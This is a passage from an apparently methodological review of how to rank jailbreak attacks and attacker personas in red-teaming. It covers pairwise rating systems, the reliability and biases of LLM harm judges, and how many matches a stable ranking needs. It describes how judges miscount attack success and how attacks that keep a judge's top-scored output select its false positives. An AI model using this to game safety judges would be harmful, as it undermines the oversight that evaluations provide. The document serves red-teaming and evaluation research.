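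*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) looked for such dimensions among the models under test and found that three of them, which it calls refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77% of the variance between models. No single safety ability could summarise the results. If targets differ in three ways, attacks probably do too, though the study didn't rank attacks. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak research, reports five separate qualities for each attack: success, stability, transfer to other targets, depth of disruption and overhead. This profile is more informative than a single rating, but a reader choosing between two attacks must still decide how much each quality matters.

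Another approach, in *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026), keeps a single list but aims for its top models to serve all users between them. In the paper's example, 60% of users rank six language models, a to f, in alphabetical order, and 40% rank them in reverse. Bradley–Terry puts a, b and c at the top, which gives the minority its three least favourite models. In a second population with identical results for every pair, everyone's favourite is a, b or c. No formula that uses only head-to-head totals can therefore determine whether the top three serve everyone.

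They therefore ask for "local stability". A list of the top k models is stable if no more than 1/k of users prefer any single model outside the list to all k models on it. In the first population, 40% of users prefer f to all of the top three, which exceeds the 33% limit, so the list is not stable. A better list would include f, even though f loses most of its matches against every other model.

Haghtalab and colleagues build their lists in rounds, each time adding a model for the users the current list serves badly. They tested the method on simulated users modelled on votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). The Bradley–Terry ranking of 20 models failed at the top four and top five when users within each group had very similar tastes, but passed at every length when tastes varied widely. Their lists passed at every length in the tests, but the mathematical guarantee is much weaker.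 For a full ranking, it allows a discontented group about 64 times the normal limit, which places no restriction on a list of 20.

In red-teaming, targets would take the place of users. A prompt could rank low on average but be the worst threat to 40% of deployed chatbots. It would belong in any short test set, but choosing the top prompts from a single overall ranking would leave it out. Red-teamers also have an easier job than LMArena, because they can run every prompt against every target instead of inferring whole rankings from a few votes.

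An archive such as the grid in *Rainbow Teaming* avoids an overall order by comparing prompts only within a cell. Copies of one attack can't displace prompts in other cells, and the order of two prompts can reverse from one kind of harm to another without causing a conflict. But the researcher has to choose the cells in advance. A grid of harms and attack styles filled by testing one target would still miss a prompt that works only on another target.

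Archives and pluralistic lists work well for choosing prompts for a test set, where coverage matters more than order, but they can't support a claim that one persona is riskier than another. To support that claim, a researcher needs separate results for each target, and should combine them into one ranking only if the rankings differ between targets no more than they would by chance.

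## Do judges give stable verdicts on which response is worse?

Separate rankings for each target can be no more reliable than the verdicts they are based on. Samvelyan and colleagues compared responses head to head because they expected language models to be better at comparing than at grading. Newer studies report mixed evidence for this. They also describe judges that consistently repeat wrong verdicts, so the kind of error matters as much as the number of errors.

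### Random errors and bias

Suppose Ruth's responses really are worse than Marco's in 60% of matches, a lead of 70 Elo points. A judge that picks the wrong winner 14% of the time, whoever is playing, will give Ruth 0.60 × 0.86 + 0.40 × 0.14 = 57% of the matches. For any true chance of winning p and error rate e, the observed chance is

p′ = e + (1 − 2e) × p

If the judge is right more than half the time, the observed win rate p′ is always on the same side of 50% as the true win rate p. With enough matches, random errors therefore shrink the gaps between ratings but don't change their order. Large gaps shrink most. If the judge is right 86% of the time, a persona that should win every match wins only 86% of them and appears only 315 Elo points ahead. At that accuracy, it also takes about twice as many matches to establish which persona leads.

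A second judge also gets 14 matches in 100 wrong, but every error favours the longer answer. Marco's answers are always longer, so Ruth now wins only 46 matches.

| Judge | Ruth's wins per 100 matches | Apparent lead |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 60 | Ruth by 70 points |
| 14 errors at random | 57 | Ruth by 50 points |
| 14 errors, all favouring the longer answer | 46 | Marco by 28 points |

Running more matches makes the last result more misleading. After 10,000 matches, the standard error of the gap is about 3.5 points, so Marco's false lead looks certain.

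The rating model gives no warning either. If the judge adds a bonus b to the log-odds for each unit of length ℓ, then

log-odds that i beats j = (θᵢ + bℓᵢ) − (θⱼ + bℓⱼ)

This is an ordinary Bradley–Terry model with different strengths. It fits the results well and predicts the same judge's future verdicts correctly. But a bias changes the order only if it is larger than the real gap. If Ruth deserved 80 wins, the 14 errors would still leave her with 66.

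### Fifty verdicts on the same pair

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) collected over 10,000 judgments to see how often a judge contradicts itself. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, each compared each of 29 pairs of answers fifty times and scored every answer fifty times on a scale of 1 to 10. The answers in each pair were deliberately close in quality to make the test hard.

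On average, 13.6% of the judge's verdicts differed from its own majority verdict over fifty votes on the same pair. Taking the majority of 11 votes instead of a single verdict would reduce this to about 5%. Nobody checked the fifty-vote majorities against human opinion, so these figures measure only the judge's consistency.

The contradictions were concentrated in about half the pairs. The judges went against their own majority 2.9% of the time on 14 pairs and 23.6% of the time on the other 15. This is why voting helped less than it would have if the errors were spread evenly. With a 14% error rate on every pair, a majority of 11 votes would be wrong only 0.2% of the time. The 5% that remained after voting comes from pairs on which the judge is nearly undecided.

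If two responses are almost equally harmful, a judge's 28 to 22 split is accurate, and recording the majority as a plain win hides how close they were.

Yagubyan also found that on many pairs each judge chose the same winner nearly every time, although the two answers' scores differed on average by only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. Yagubyan concludes that forcing a choice exaggerates small or nonexistent differences. But both sets of answers averaged above 9 out of 10, which left little room for the scores to show a difference that a direct comparison could still detect. Human verdicts on the same pairs would be needed to decide between these explanations.

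The results don't favour scoring either. A single score had a margin of error of about 1.2 points, several times the typical gap between two answers, so the result of a scored match between them would be largely luck.

Collecting more votes would not remove all of the instability. The two judges' majority verdicts agreed on only 22 of the 29 pairs, and rewording the instructions without changing their meaning reversed the majority in 5 of 20 cases. Setting the temperature to zero reduced self-contradiction to 2.8% for one judge and 7.9% for the other, but this only makes a judge's verdicts more repeatable.

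### Is comparing better than scoring?

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, makes the strongest case for comparing. The study used 350,000 judgments to separate real differences between language models from differences that depend on the judge. With one judge and an unlimited number of test questions, the reliability of the scores approaches a ceiling:

ceiling = σₛ² / (σₛ² + σₛⱼ²)

Here σₛ² is the variance between the models being tested, and σₛⱼ² is the variance from different judges favouring different models. The number of questions doesn't appear in the formula, so adding questions can't average out one judge's preferences.

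When nine judges scored answers from 0 to 5, the ceiling ranged from 0.600 to 0.792 across four sets of questions. When four judges instead compared each model's answers with those of a fixed opponent, with each pair presented in both orders, the ceiling rose to 0.986. The judges largely agreed about which models won more often, even when they disagreed about scores.

The real advantage is probably smaller than those figures suggest. The comparison test covered only 11 models and 19 questions, and the nine scoring judges included one that Anand had chosen because it was weak. With six current judges, the scoring ceilings rose to between 0.798 and 0.929. On one question set, replacing a generic scale with the benchmark's own grading template and reference answers also raised the ceiling, from 0.623 to 0.798.

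Anand's result is compatible with Yagubyan's, because a judge's verdicts can vary on individual close pairs and still have a stable average over many pairs. But high reliability means only that judges agree with one another, and they could all share a bias toward long answers.

Huang and Zhou (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, compared GPT-4o-mini's assessments of 232 machine learning conference submissions with human reviewers' scores. They had the model score each abstract directly, then compare abstracts in pairs, and computed Elo ratings from the comparisons. The rank correlation with the human scores was 0.422 for direct scoring and 0.410 for Elo, a difference that chance could easily explain.

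Elo looked much better than direct scoring at deciding which papers to reject. With the cut-off at 6 out of 10, Elo rejected 66.4% of the papers that reviewers had scored below 6, and direct scoring rejected only 4.3%. This was because direct scoring put 97% of the papers between 6 and 8, while the researchers had stretched the Elo ratings to fill the whole scale from 1 to 10.

They then repeated the test on 11,513 papers, moving each method's cut-off so that it rejected the correct share of papers. Direct scoring now agreed slightly better with the reviewers, with a Cohen's κ of 0.112 against 0.079 for Elo (κ is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement), and needed about a quarter as many calls to the model. The earlier advantage of comparing papers had come from where the scores fell relative to the cut-off rather than from ranking the papers better.

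A researcher who only wants a ranking can therefore gain little from Elo's wider spread. Comparisons still have one practical use, which is breaking ties. Direct scoring gave 87 of the 232 papers the same top score. A red-teamer choosing twenty of 87 tied attacks would need some way to separate them, though better grading instructions might work as well as a tournament.

### Do judges agree with people about harm?

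In *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?*, Atil, Gupta and colleagues (2025) asked about harm, which none of those three studies did. They gave 984 prompts to three small models, and pairs of students ranked the three responses to each prompt from least to most harmful. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B then ranked the same responses.

The researchers measured agreement with rank-biased overlap, which runs from 0 to 1. The language models scored 0.70 to 0.79 with one another but only 0.53 to 0.60 with the students. To check whether careless students caused the gap, two experts ranked the responses to 85 of the prompts. Their overlap was 0.66 with the students, 0.57 with Claude, 0.50 with GPT-4o and 0.44 with Llama. Shared bias among the models is a more likely reason for these figures than student error, which doesn't explain them on its own. All three models are now old,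 and newer ones may do better.

Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *HarmMetric Eval*, identified one such bias. For each harmful request, they assembled four harmful responses and eight harmless ones, then checked whether a judge scored the harmful ones higher. Among existing methods, the best language model judge reached 0.750 out of 1, while a simple count of the words a response shares with a known harmful answer reached 0.823. The researchers' own language model judges reached 0.786 with more precise instructions and 0.896 with extra training on 300 examples.

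The existing judges erred mainly on empty agreement, such as a response that promises a guide and then stops. One set of instructions told GPT-4o to treat these responses as harmless, but it still gave them an average score of 0.961 on a scale from 0 to 1. Averaging three evaluations of every response did not correct the error. The word count avoids this error partly because an empty promise contains few words, so it could easily give longer responses higher scores just for their length. It also needs a known harmful answer for comparison.

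Pass/fail judges vary even more. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested four of them on 596 responses that three people had labelled. Precision is the share of flagged responses that people also labelled harmful, and recall is the share of harmful responses that the judge flagged. The last column, calculated from Gao's figures, gives the success rate each judge would report for the same responses.

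| Judge | Precision | Recall | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | | | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

If Qwen2.5-3B judged pass/fail matches between randomly chosen responses from this set, 94% would be draws, compared with about half under the human labels. But the three general models are small, and Gao did not tune their instructions.

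A larger model with better instructions does much better. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, five of the six judges ran on the same 27-billion-parameter model, so the differences between those five came from their procedures. The most accurate, JADES, breaks a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the response on each. It matched the human labels on 92.3% of 400 responses in a dataset built by its own developers, and on 95.2% of 330 responses in a dataset they had no part in building.

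The judge from *JailbreakBench*, which gives one overall verdict, was 85.5% accurate on the second dataset, but calling every response a failure would have been 78% accurate. More than a third of the responses the judge counted as successes were failures.

People also disagree, though less often, with three experts agreeing on about 95% of labels in *JailbreakBench* (2024). A judge's accuracy also doesn't carry over from one dataset to the next. The HarmBench classifier agreed with the JailbreakBench experts only 78.3% of the time, compared with 90% in Gao's test, largely because JailbreakBench included harmless requests whose answers the classifier often flagged.

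### Errors that favour one side

Low recall alone doesn't reorder candidates, because a judge that misses half of each candidate's successes, and makes no other mistakes, halves every success rate. Errors that differ between candidates can change the order, as Ruth and Marco's success rates showed earlier.

Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, found that the choice of judge can change which model looks weaker. They gave eight judges the same 1,040 responses, half from Llama 2 and half from Llama 3, all produced with one attack method. By the researchers' own labels, the attack succeeded on 4.2% of the Llama 2 responses and 5.0% of the Llama 3 responses, which is no real difference. The HarmBench classifier put the rates at 4.4% and 1.9%, making Llama 2 look weaker, while OpenAI's moderation tool put them at 3.5% and 7.7%, making Llama 3 look weaker.

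Each judge made a particular kind of error. The HarmBench classifier missed 14 Llama 3 responses that contained misinformation. The moderation tool flagged 32 Llama 3 refusals, mostly because they mentioned bombs or other weapons. Wan and colleagues were comparing targets, but the HarmBench classifier would also underrate a persona that specialises in misinformation, because it would miss some of that persona's successes.

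The eight judges were unanimous on 928 of the 1,040 responses, but nearly all of these were plain failures. They split on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 real successes. They still agreed when the difference between attack methods was large, with all eight ranking a second method at least 58 percentage points above the first. The human labels came from a single annotator, so they are only a reference point.

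*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports worse results. It uses human labels for 6,642 responses from four models to five attack methods. On a sample balanced between harmful and harmless responses, four widely used judges were on average only slightly more accurate than a coin flip, and their accuracy varied with the attack, the target model and the subject.

Those responses were unusually hard to judge, because the researchers labelled only the ones that another automatic judge had already called harmful. People agreed with that first judge on only 1,437 of them. The figures are therefore a poor guide to a judge's accuracy on ordinary responses, but they are more relevant to a tournament like the one in *PatchBench*, which also ranked only responses that a classifier had flagged.

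The study also found that attacks which generate many responses and keep the one a judge scores highest tend to select that judge's false positives. A persona with more attempts could rise in the ranking for the same reason.

### Swapping, voting and panels

Position bias, a preference for the response shown first (or second), is the easiest bias to remove. In Anand's comparisons, a model won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. If two candidates were equal, always showing the same one first would give it a false lead of about 30 Elo points. The effect reached 25 percentage points for one model, enough for a false lead of 89 Elo points.

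Yagubyan reports that GPT-4o-mini, as a judge, preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 pairs. But GPT-4o-mini had also written the answers labelled "first", so it may have been favouring its own work.

The remedy is to run each comparison in both orders and average the results. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, use

p′ᵢⱼ = ½ × (pᵢⱼ + 1 − pⱼᵢ)

where pᵢⱼ is the judge's probability that i is better when i comes first, and pⱼᵢ is its probability that j is better when j comes first. If a judge gives Marco 70% when he comes first and Ruth 60% when she does, Marco's corrected figure is 55%. This doubles the number of judge calls. Randomising the order costs nothing extra and turns position bias into random error, which more matches can average out.

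Swapping the order of the two responses doesn't remove a judge's bias about length or tone, because neither changes with position. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites an experiment by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) in which an apologetic opening shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%. If the organiser records a draw whenever the two orders give opposite winners, TrueSkill would also treat the judge's inconsistency as evidence that the candidates are equally strong.

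Repeated votes reduce random error if the judge makes a new judgment each time. Anand found that 99.8% of supposedly repeated judgments were identical copies, because the service that relayed the requests had saved the first reply and returned it again. A researcher who missed this would have concluded the judges were perfectly consistent.

Majority voting also makes a biased judge's mistakes more consistent. If bias gives a judge a 40% chance of choosing the right response in a pair, the majority of 11 votes will be right only 25% of the time. Entering the 11 votes as 11 matches would shrink σ too far, as reusing a saved response does.

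A panel of different judges can cancel out biases that its members don't share. Owiredu-Ashley had Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 each score every response from 1 (a flat refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and counted a median of at least 4 as a success. All three judges agreed on each of the four successes. Most of the disagreements were between 1 and 2, where a judge must decide whether a refusal that acknowledges the topic is softer than one that doesn't.

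With a cut-off at 4, those disagreements do not matter. But in a tournament where the higher score wins, they would decide most matches between two failed attacks, so much of the ranking would depend on the least reliable distinction on the scale. Four successes in 15 conversations are also too few to show how well the judges agree about real harm. The same three models served as judges and targets, and the sample was too small to show whether they scored their own responses more leniently.

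Qian and colleagues give more weight to the more reliable judges, and they estimate reliability without any human labels. Their model is

P(judge k prefers i to j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − θⱼ)/dₖ))

Each judge has its own dₖ, which the software estimates together with the strengths. A small dₖ means the judge's preferences follow the common ranking sharply, and a large one means they are vague or inconsistent. The method needs the probabilities behind each verdict, which the researchers could get only from open models.

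In a test with eight small judges on 1,600 summaries of news articles, averaging the judges' probabilities gave a rank correlation with human scores of 0.452. An ordinary Bradley–Terry fit raised that to 0.494, and adding weights to the fit raised it only to 0.505.

The weights correlated more strongly with the judges' consistency (0.90, measured by how rarely a judge's preferences formed a cycle) than with their accuracy (0.72, measured by how well the judge agreed with people). A judge that always picks the longer answer never produces a cycle, so it can look highly reliable. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that if most of the panel shares such a preference, their method will keep it.

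Only outside evidence can expose a bias that the whole panel shares. An organiser can have people judge a sample of matches without seeing the panel's verdicts, then check whether the panel's errors favour particular candidates. The sample should concentrate on contested matches between candidates with close ratings, because judges agree on the easy ones. Correcting for length in the rating formula instead could remove real differences in harm along with the bias, because detailed harmful advice takes more words than vague advice.

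## How many comparisons does a stable ranking need?

The number of matches a ranking needs depends mainly on how far apart the candidates are and how much of the order has to be right. Even a judge that never made a mistake couldn't reliably rank two close candidates from a handful of matches, because randomness in the attacker's and target's sampling would decide many of those matches.

### A rule of thumb

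Suppose a candidate plays n decisive matches against opponents that are exactly as strong as it is and have known ratings. It should win about half of them, and its observed share of wins, p, has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n) = 0.5/√n

Ratings use log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Near p = 0.5, the log-odds change four times as fast as p, so their standard error is 2/√n. One unit of log-odds is 173.7 Elo points, which gives

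standard error of a rating ≈ 347/√n Elo points

After 50 matches, a candidate's rating has a standard error of 49 points, so the 95% interval runs almost 100 points either way. The gap between two candidates with 50 matches each has a standard error of 69 points, because both ratings contribute error.

A test at the usual 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a real gap if the gap is 2.8 times its standard error. When two candidates play each other directly, the gap has a standard error of 347/√n, so the number of decisive matches they need is

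n ≈ (2.8 × 347 / gap)²

It takes about 160 decisive matches between Marco and Ruth to detect his 77-point lead, which came from success rates of 40% and 30%. If they play only other candidates, each needs about 320.

| True gap in Elo points | Stronger candidate's share of wins | Decisive matches, if the two play each other | Decisive matches for each candidate, if they meet only others |
|---|---|---|---|
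| 25 | 54% | 1,500 | 3,000 |
| 50 | 57% | 380 | 760 |
| 77 | 61% | 160 | 320 |
| 100 | 64% | 95 | 190 |
| 200 | 76% | 24 | 47 |

Halving the rating gap between two neighbours quadruples the number of matches needed to order them reliably. *(Towards) Scalable Reliable Automated Evaluation with Large Language Models* (2026) recommends publishing these gaps along with the ranks, and the table gives a second reason to do so. A reader who knows the gaps and the number of matches can work out which parts of the order are reliable.

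The table counts only decisive matches. Marco and Ruth draw 54% of their matches, so they need about 350 to get 160 decisive ones. The two personas from earlier that succeed in 6% and 2% of attempts are much further apart, at 198 points, but they draw 92% of their matches and need about 300 to get 24 decisive ones. *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation* (Levtsov and Ustalov, 2025) reports the effect of draws on Bradley–Terry rankings of text classifiers. The rankings were poor when 88% of comparisons were draws, but stayed the same across random samples when about two-thirds were draws.

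The rule agrees well with at least one large tournament. *Parallel Language Models via Variational Decoding* (2026) rated 167 language models and variants, with at least 400 matches each and 87,958 in total. For 400 matches, the rule predicts a 95% interval of ±34 points, and the paper reports about ±30 to ±39 for its main models.

It is too optimistic when matches are lopsided. The information in a match is proportional to p(1 − p), which falls from 0.25 for an even match to 0.08 when one side leads by 400 points. A candidate that far above its opponents needs three times as many matches for the same precision. In *RankJudge* (2026), which rates language models as judges, the top model has an interval of ±80 points and the sixth-ranked model ±47, because the best judges win most of their matches easily.

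A perfect record over very few matches can greatly overstate a player's strength. In *Age of LLM* (2026), a tournament in a strategy game, GPT-5.5 won all seven of its matches. The 95% interval for its win rate runs from 59% to 100%, and a 59% win rate corresponds to a lead of only about 60 Elo points over its opponents. The paper calls for at least 20 matches per pairing, with sides swapped, and for repeated runs. Twenty direct matches would reliably detect a gap of about 220 Elo points, but not a much smaller one.

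### Fifty matches per candidate

The closest direct evidence from red-teaming is the tournament described earlier, in which Canesse and colleagues ranked 6,380 harmful responses from eight models so they could read the top 200 for each model. A language model judged random pairs of responses from the same model, and the researchers updated the Elo ratings with K = 40. In a preliminary analysis, the scores became "approximately stable" after about 40 matches per response, so the researchers required at least 50 per response, or at least 159,500 matches in total.

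They took the ranking procedure from *Activation Surgery*, in which Jenny, Dentan and colleagues (2026) started every response at 1000, used K = 40, ran 25 times as many matches as there were candidates, and checked the top three by hand. Each match involves two candidates, so this also averages 50 matches per candidate. Two researchers worked on both papers, so the second use of this number is not independent support for it.

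Canesse and colleagues don't define "stable" or publish the analysis. The most likely meaning is that the ratings stopped drifting away from their starting value, because Elo's own arithmetic predicts that this happens at about 40 matches. For a candidate near the middle of the pool, each match closes on average a fixed fraction of the distance between its current rating and its proper level:

fraction closed per match ≈ K × ln 10 / 1600

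With K = 40 the fraction is 5.8%, and 39 matches close 90% of the distance.

An Elo rating can stop drifting and still be wrong. With K = 40, every match between equally rated candidates moves each rating by 20 points, which leaves a typical error of about 60 points. More matches don't reduce this error, because each new result reduces the weight of earlier ones. The final ratings are about as precise as a batch fit to 34 matches per candidate.

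Two candidates with a true gap of 77 points would therefore finish in the wrong order about 18% of the time, whether they had played 50 matches each or 5,000. A Bradley–Terry fit would misorder them 13% of the time after 50 matches each and 0.3% of the time after 320. Anyone who has saved the match results of an Elo tournament can run that fit without collecting more verdicts.

A smaller K reduces the error but makes the ratings adjust more slowly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives K = 4 as the value used in Chatbot Arena. That value would cut the typical error to about 19 points, but a candidate would need about 400 matches to move 90% of the way from its starting rating to its true rating.

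Another common remedy is to shuffle the matches many times, run Elo on each order and average the ratings. Daynauth and colleagues found that Elo still struggled to produce a stable ranking after more than 1,000 reorderings, and they recommend against using Elo to rank language models. Shuffling removes the effect of match order but adds no new results. In the smaller of their two datasets, each model had about 500 matches, so the gap between two models has a standard error of about 22 points whichever rating formula is used, which would leave the order of closely rated models uncertain.

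Fifty matches were probably enough for Canesse and colleagues' purpose. They had about 800 failures per model on average and needed 50 good ones, so reading the top 200 gave them a wide margin. Suppose the true strengths of 800 failures follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 200 Elo points. The 50th-strongest failure is then about 170 points above the 200th, and with a typical error of 60 points, it would fall out of the top 200 less than 1% of the time. If the standard deviation were only 100 points, it would fall out about 11% of the time. The paper doesn't report the actual spread.

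These candidates were also fixed pieces of text, so a new match needed only another verdict. A match between personas takes more work, because each persona must write a new attack and each attack needs a new response.

### How TrueSkill ratings settle

Gould and colleagues ran a tournament in which six language models set coding questions for one another over 50 rounds. Their chart shows the models' TrueSkill ratings moving sharply at first and then levelling off, but they don't report how many matches this took. If each pair produces one result per round, as they describe, each model played 250 matches in total.

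The final values of μ were 30.7 for Claude Sonnet 4, 25.7 for Sonnet 3.5, 24.7 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 24.1 for GPT-4o, 21.8 for Claude Haiku 3 and 21.7 for Haiku 3.5. With the default settings, Sonnet 4's five-point lead over Sonnet 3.5 means it would win about 80% of their decisive matches. The 0.1-point gap between the two Haiku models means a win rate of only 50.7% for Haiku 3, and confirming that lead would take more than 40,000 decisive matches. The chart therefore supports Sonnet 4's first place and a rough grouping of the others, but not the order of the two Haiku models.

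Levelling off is also weak evidence of a stable ranking, because TrueSkill makes smaller updates to μ as σ falls. When one newcomer beats another, each μ moves by 4.2 points, but a win between equals with σ = 1 moves each by only 0.13. The line on the chart would flatten even if the results were as unpredictable as before.

More reassuringly, the existing models kept their order when Gould and colleagues added the two Sonnet models, whichever they added first. Four of the models also played five separate games, with different information available to the question-setters in each. Sonnet 3.5 came first and Haiku 3 last in all five.

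Their match results are also much less noisy than those in red-teaming, where a match usually compares one response with another. Before comparing two models on a question, the software has each model answer it repeatedly, with the options reshuffled, until the standard deviation of the model's score falls below 0.05. A model that is right half the time needs about 100 tries to reach that precision.

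The relative scoring rule described earlier also uses 0.05 as its limit for a draw, treating smaller differences as noise, but this limit is too narrow. If two scores each have a standard deviation of 0.05, their difference has a standard deviation of 0.07. Two equally good models that each answer correctly half the time would therefore differ by more than 0.05 in almost half their matches, and those matches would count as wins. These false wins should be split equally between the two models, so they add noise rather than bias, but an organiser who wants a draw to mean "no detectable difference" needs a limit of about 0.14.

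### Why Microsoft's minimum is so low

According to Microsoft Research's guide to TrueSkill, the system needs at least 12 games per player to identify skill in a two-player game, and possibly up to three times as many. These figures are far below the hundreds in the table because of how the guide estimates them.

There are n! possible orders of n players, and finding the right one takes about n × log₂(n) yes-or-no answers. If the better player always wins, a well-chosen game supplies one such answer. Each game involves two players, so

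games per player ≈ 2 × log₂(n)

For n = 50 this is 11.3, which rounds up to 12. All eight entries in the guide's table, including those for team games, fit the same calculation with n = 50, which is also the number of skill levels on the guide's example scale.

According to the guide, a game can lose up to 75% of its information because the better player doesn't always win. The loss is greater between close candidates. When the stronger one wins 61% of decisive matches, as Marco does against Ruth, a match provides only 0.035 bits of information about which is stronger. By the rule of thumb, 12 decisive matches each would leave a standard error of 100 points on each rating, and the two would finish in the wrong order 29% of the time. With 36 matches each, they would still do so 17% of the time.

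Those error rates are acceptable for matchmaking. The guide describes TrueSkill's main purpose as minimizing the number of games needed to find players suitable opponents. A wrong rating leads to one poorly matched game, and the result helps correct the rating. A published claim that one persona is riskier than another isn't corrected this way, and readers may act on it for years.

TrueSkill's drift setting τ also limits its precision. With the default settings, σ for evenly matched players can't fall much below 0.8, or about 37 Elo points, so a tournament of thousands of matches would give ratings no more precise than a batch fit to about 90 matches per candidate. This is another reason to set τ to zero when the candidates are fixed.

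Even with τ at its default, TrueSkill adapts slowly to large changes in skill, which Microsoft designed it to follow over 50 to 100 games. If a developer updates the target halfway through a tournament, the ratings could mix results from both versions for that long, so starting again would be safer.

### Full orders and shortlists

Comparing every pair in a pool of 50 candidates takes 1,225 matches, but sorting them takes far fewer if the stronger candidate always wins. If A beats B and B beats C, A would also beat C, so that match is unnecessary. The theoretical minimum for 50 candidates is 215 matches. Levtsov and Ustalov cite a 2017 result by Maystre and Grossglauser, based on the quicksort algorithm, that the comparisons needed to rank n items grow in proportion to n × log n. The number of pairs grows with n², so sorting saves more matches as the pool gets larger.

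The number of matches grows with the number of candidates at this rate, but in red-teaming the small rating gaps between neighbours add more to the total. Suppose 50 personas are spread evenly over 400 Elo points, so that neighbours are about 8 points apart. Separating one pair of neighbours takes about 14,000 decisive matches, and separating all 49 pairs takes about 700,000.

*Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) shows why such uncertainty is easy to overlook. In its Bradley–Terry model with equally spaced strengths, nearly all three-way cycles involve close neighbours, so their number grows in proportion to the number of candidates, n, while the number of possible triples grows with n³. In a large pool, an overall consistency score can therefore look excellent even though each candidate is still hard to tell from the next. The paper also notes that differences between runs depend on the number of comparisons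 and the rating method as well as on the judge's consistency.

*PerfArena* (2026) ranks 13 language models, which form 78 pairs, in tournaments based on the performance of the code they write. In one competition, each pair had about 50 duels over speed, or roughly 600 per model. After a correction for testing many pairs at once, 33 of the 78 pairs differed significantly. In another competition, with 661 duels per pair and nearly 8,000 per model, 53 pairs did. The competitions used different problems, so the number of duels may not explain the whole increase.

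Both counts fell, from 33 to 21 and from 53 to 42, when the analysis resampled whole problems instead of smaller units. Duels over the same problem tend to have similar results, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent duels. The same would apply to red-teaming matches that share a harmful request, so 300 matches on five requests would provide less evidence than 300 matches on different requests.

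More matches can't separate candidates that don't differ. When *PerfArena* ranked the models by peak memory use instead, none of the 78 pairs in the larger competition differed significantly, and an overall test found no clear evidence that the models differed at all (p = 0.092). Rating software will produce a ranking even when there are no real differences. When Levtsov and Ustalov simulated three models that gave random yes-or-no answers, the Bradley–Terry ranking systematically favoured one of them. A red-teamer should therefore first test whether the candidates differ at all. One simple test shuffles the candidates' names within each match many times and checks whether the real ratings are more spread out than those from the shuffled matches.

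Finding the top ten of the same 50 personas takes roughly 20,000 decisive matches, compared with 700,000 for the full order, because only personas near the cutoff need many matches to place. Separating the tenth from the eleventh takes about 14,000. The ninth and twelfth are 24 points apart and need only about 1,600, and the eighth and thirteenth need fewer than 600. If either the tenth or the eleventh is acceptable, about 4,000 matches are enough.

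A researcher can usually accept that last compromise. Two personas 8 points apart are almost equally effective, so swapping them doesn't harm a test set. Their order matters only if the researcher reports that one made the top ten and the other didn't.

### What adaptive pairing saves

The figures for the top ten are based on the assumption that the organiser knows which candidates are near the cutoff. With adaptive pairing, the organiser learns this during the tournament by using early results to choose later matches.

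The simplest version is a Swiss tournament, a format borrowed from chess. Huang and Zhou included one when they compared ways to assess 232 conference papers. The first round paired papers at random, and seven more rounds paired papers with similar scores while avoiding repeats. Eight is log₂(232) rounded up. Microsoft's formula gives about twice as many matches per paper for a full order, even if the better paper always wins. The eight rounds take 928 comparisons, while comparing every possible pair would take 26,796. But eight matches per paper give a standard error of more than 120 Elo points, so the format can separate strong papers from weak ones but not settle the order within either group.

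*Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026) uses a more flexible scheme to rate 229 acts from a language model's moral judgments. It allows 1,717 comparisons, about 15 per act, and chooses the first 30% at random. After that, the software draws up to 500 pairs at a time and picks the best one, favouring acts with close ratings and few comparisons so far. It also prefers pairs from different moral categories, which helps connect the whole pool. The random phase matters because early ratings are mostly noise, and pairing by them would use up comparisons on acts that only appear to be close.

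Pairing candidates of equal strength saves only a modest share of matches. If true strengths have a standard deviation of 200 Elo points, a random match carries about 68% as much information as an even one, so perfect pairing would save about a third of the matches. With a standard deviation of 100 points, it would save about an eighth. Personas played by the same attacking model may well be closer in strength than that. If so, random pairing is nearly as good and much simpler.

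Stopping early on candidates whose place is already clear saves more matches. In the example above, a persona 150 points below the cutoff needs only about 40 matches, and the organiser can use the rest on candidates near the cutoff. To do this, the software should choose candidates whose intervals still include the cutoff, rather than the two with the closest ratings.

Adaptive pairing matches strong candidates with strong opponents, so everyone wins about half the time and plain win rates are useless for ranking. The organiser needs a formula that accounts for the strength of each opponent, preferably one fitted to all the results at once. Adaptive pairing also tempts the organiser to stop as soon as the desired candidate is ahead. Testing for significance at the 5% level after every match and stopping at the first significant result produces far more than 5% false findings, so the organiser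 should fix the number of matches in advance or use a test designed for repeated checks.

When a research claim concerns only two personas, most of the tournament is unnecessary. Confirming Marco's lead takes 160 decisive matches if the two personas play each other, but 640 if they play other candidates instead (320 each). The direct result shows only which of the two is stronger against the chosen targets and tasks, but it doesn't depend on who else was in the pool. If an earlier tournament suggested the comparison, all 160 matches should be new, because top-ranked candidates have usually had some luck and their measured lead tends to be too large.

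## Do independent runs produce the same ranking?

A ranking that has settled within one tournament may come out differently in the next. Canesse and colleagues judged their Elo scores stable from a single tournament, which can't show whether a second would produce the same ranking. The direct test is to run the whole tournament again and compare the two rankings. Each run has to start from fresh ratings, because ratings carried over from the first run would include the effects of chance in that run and make the two rankings agree more than they should.

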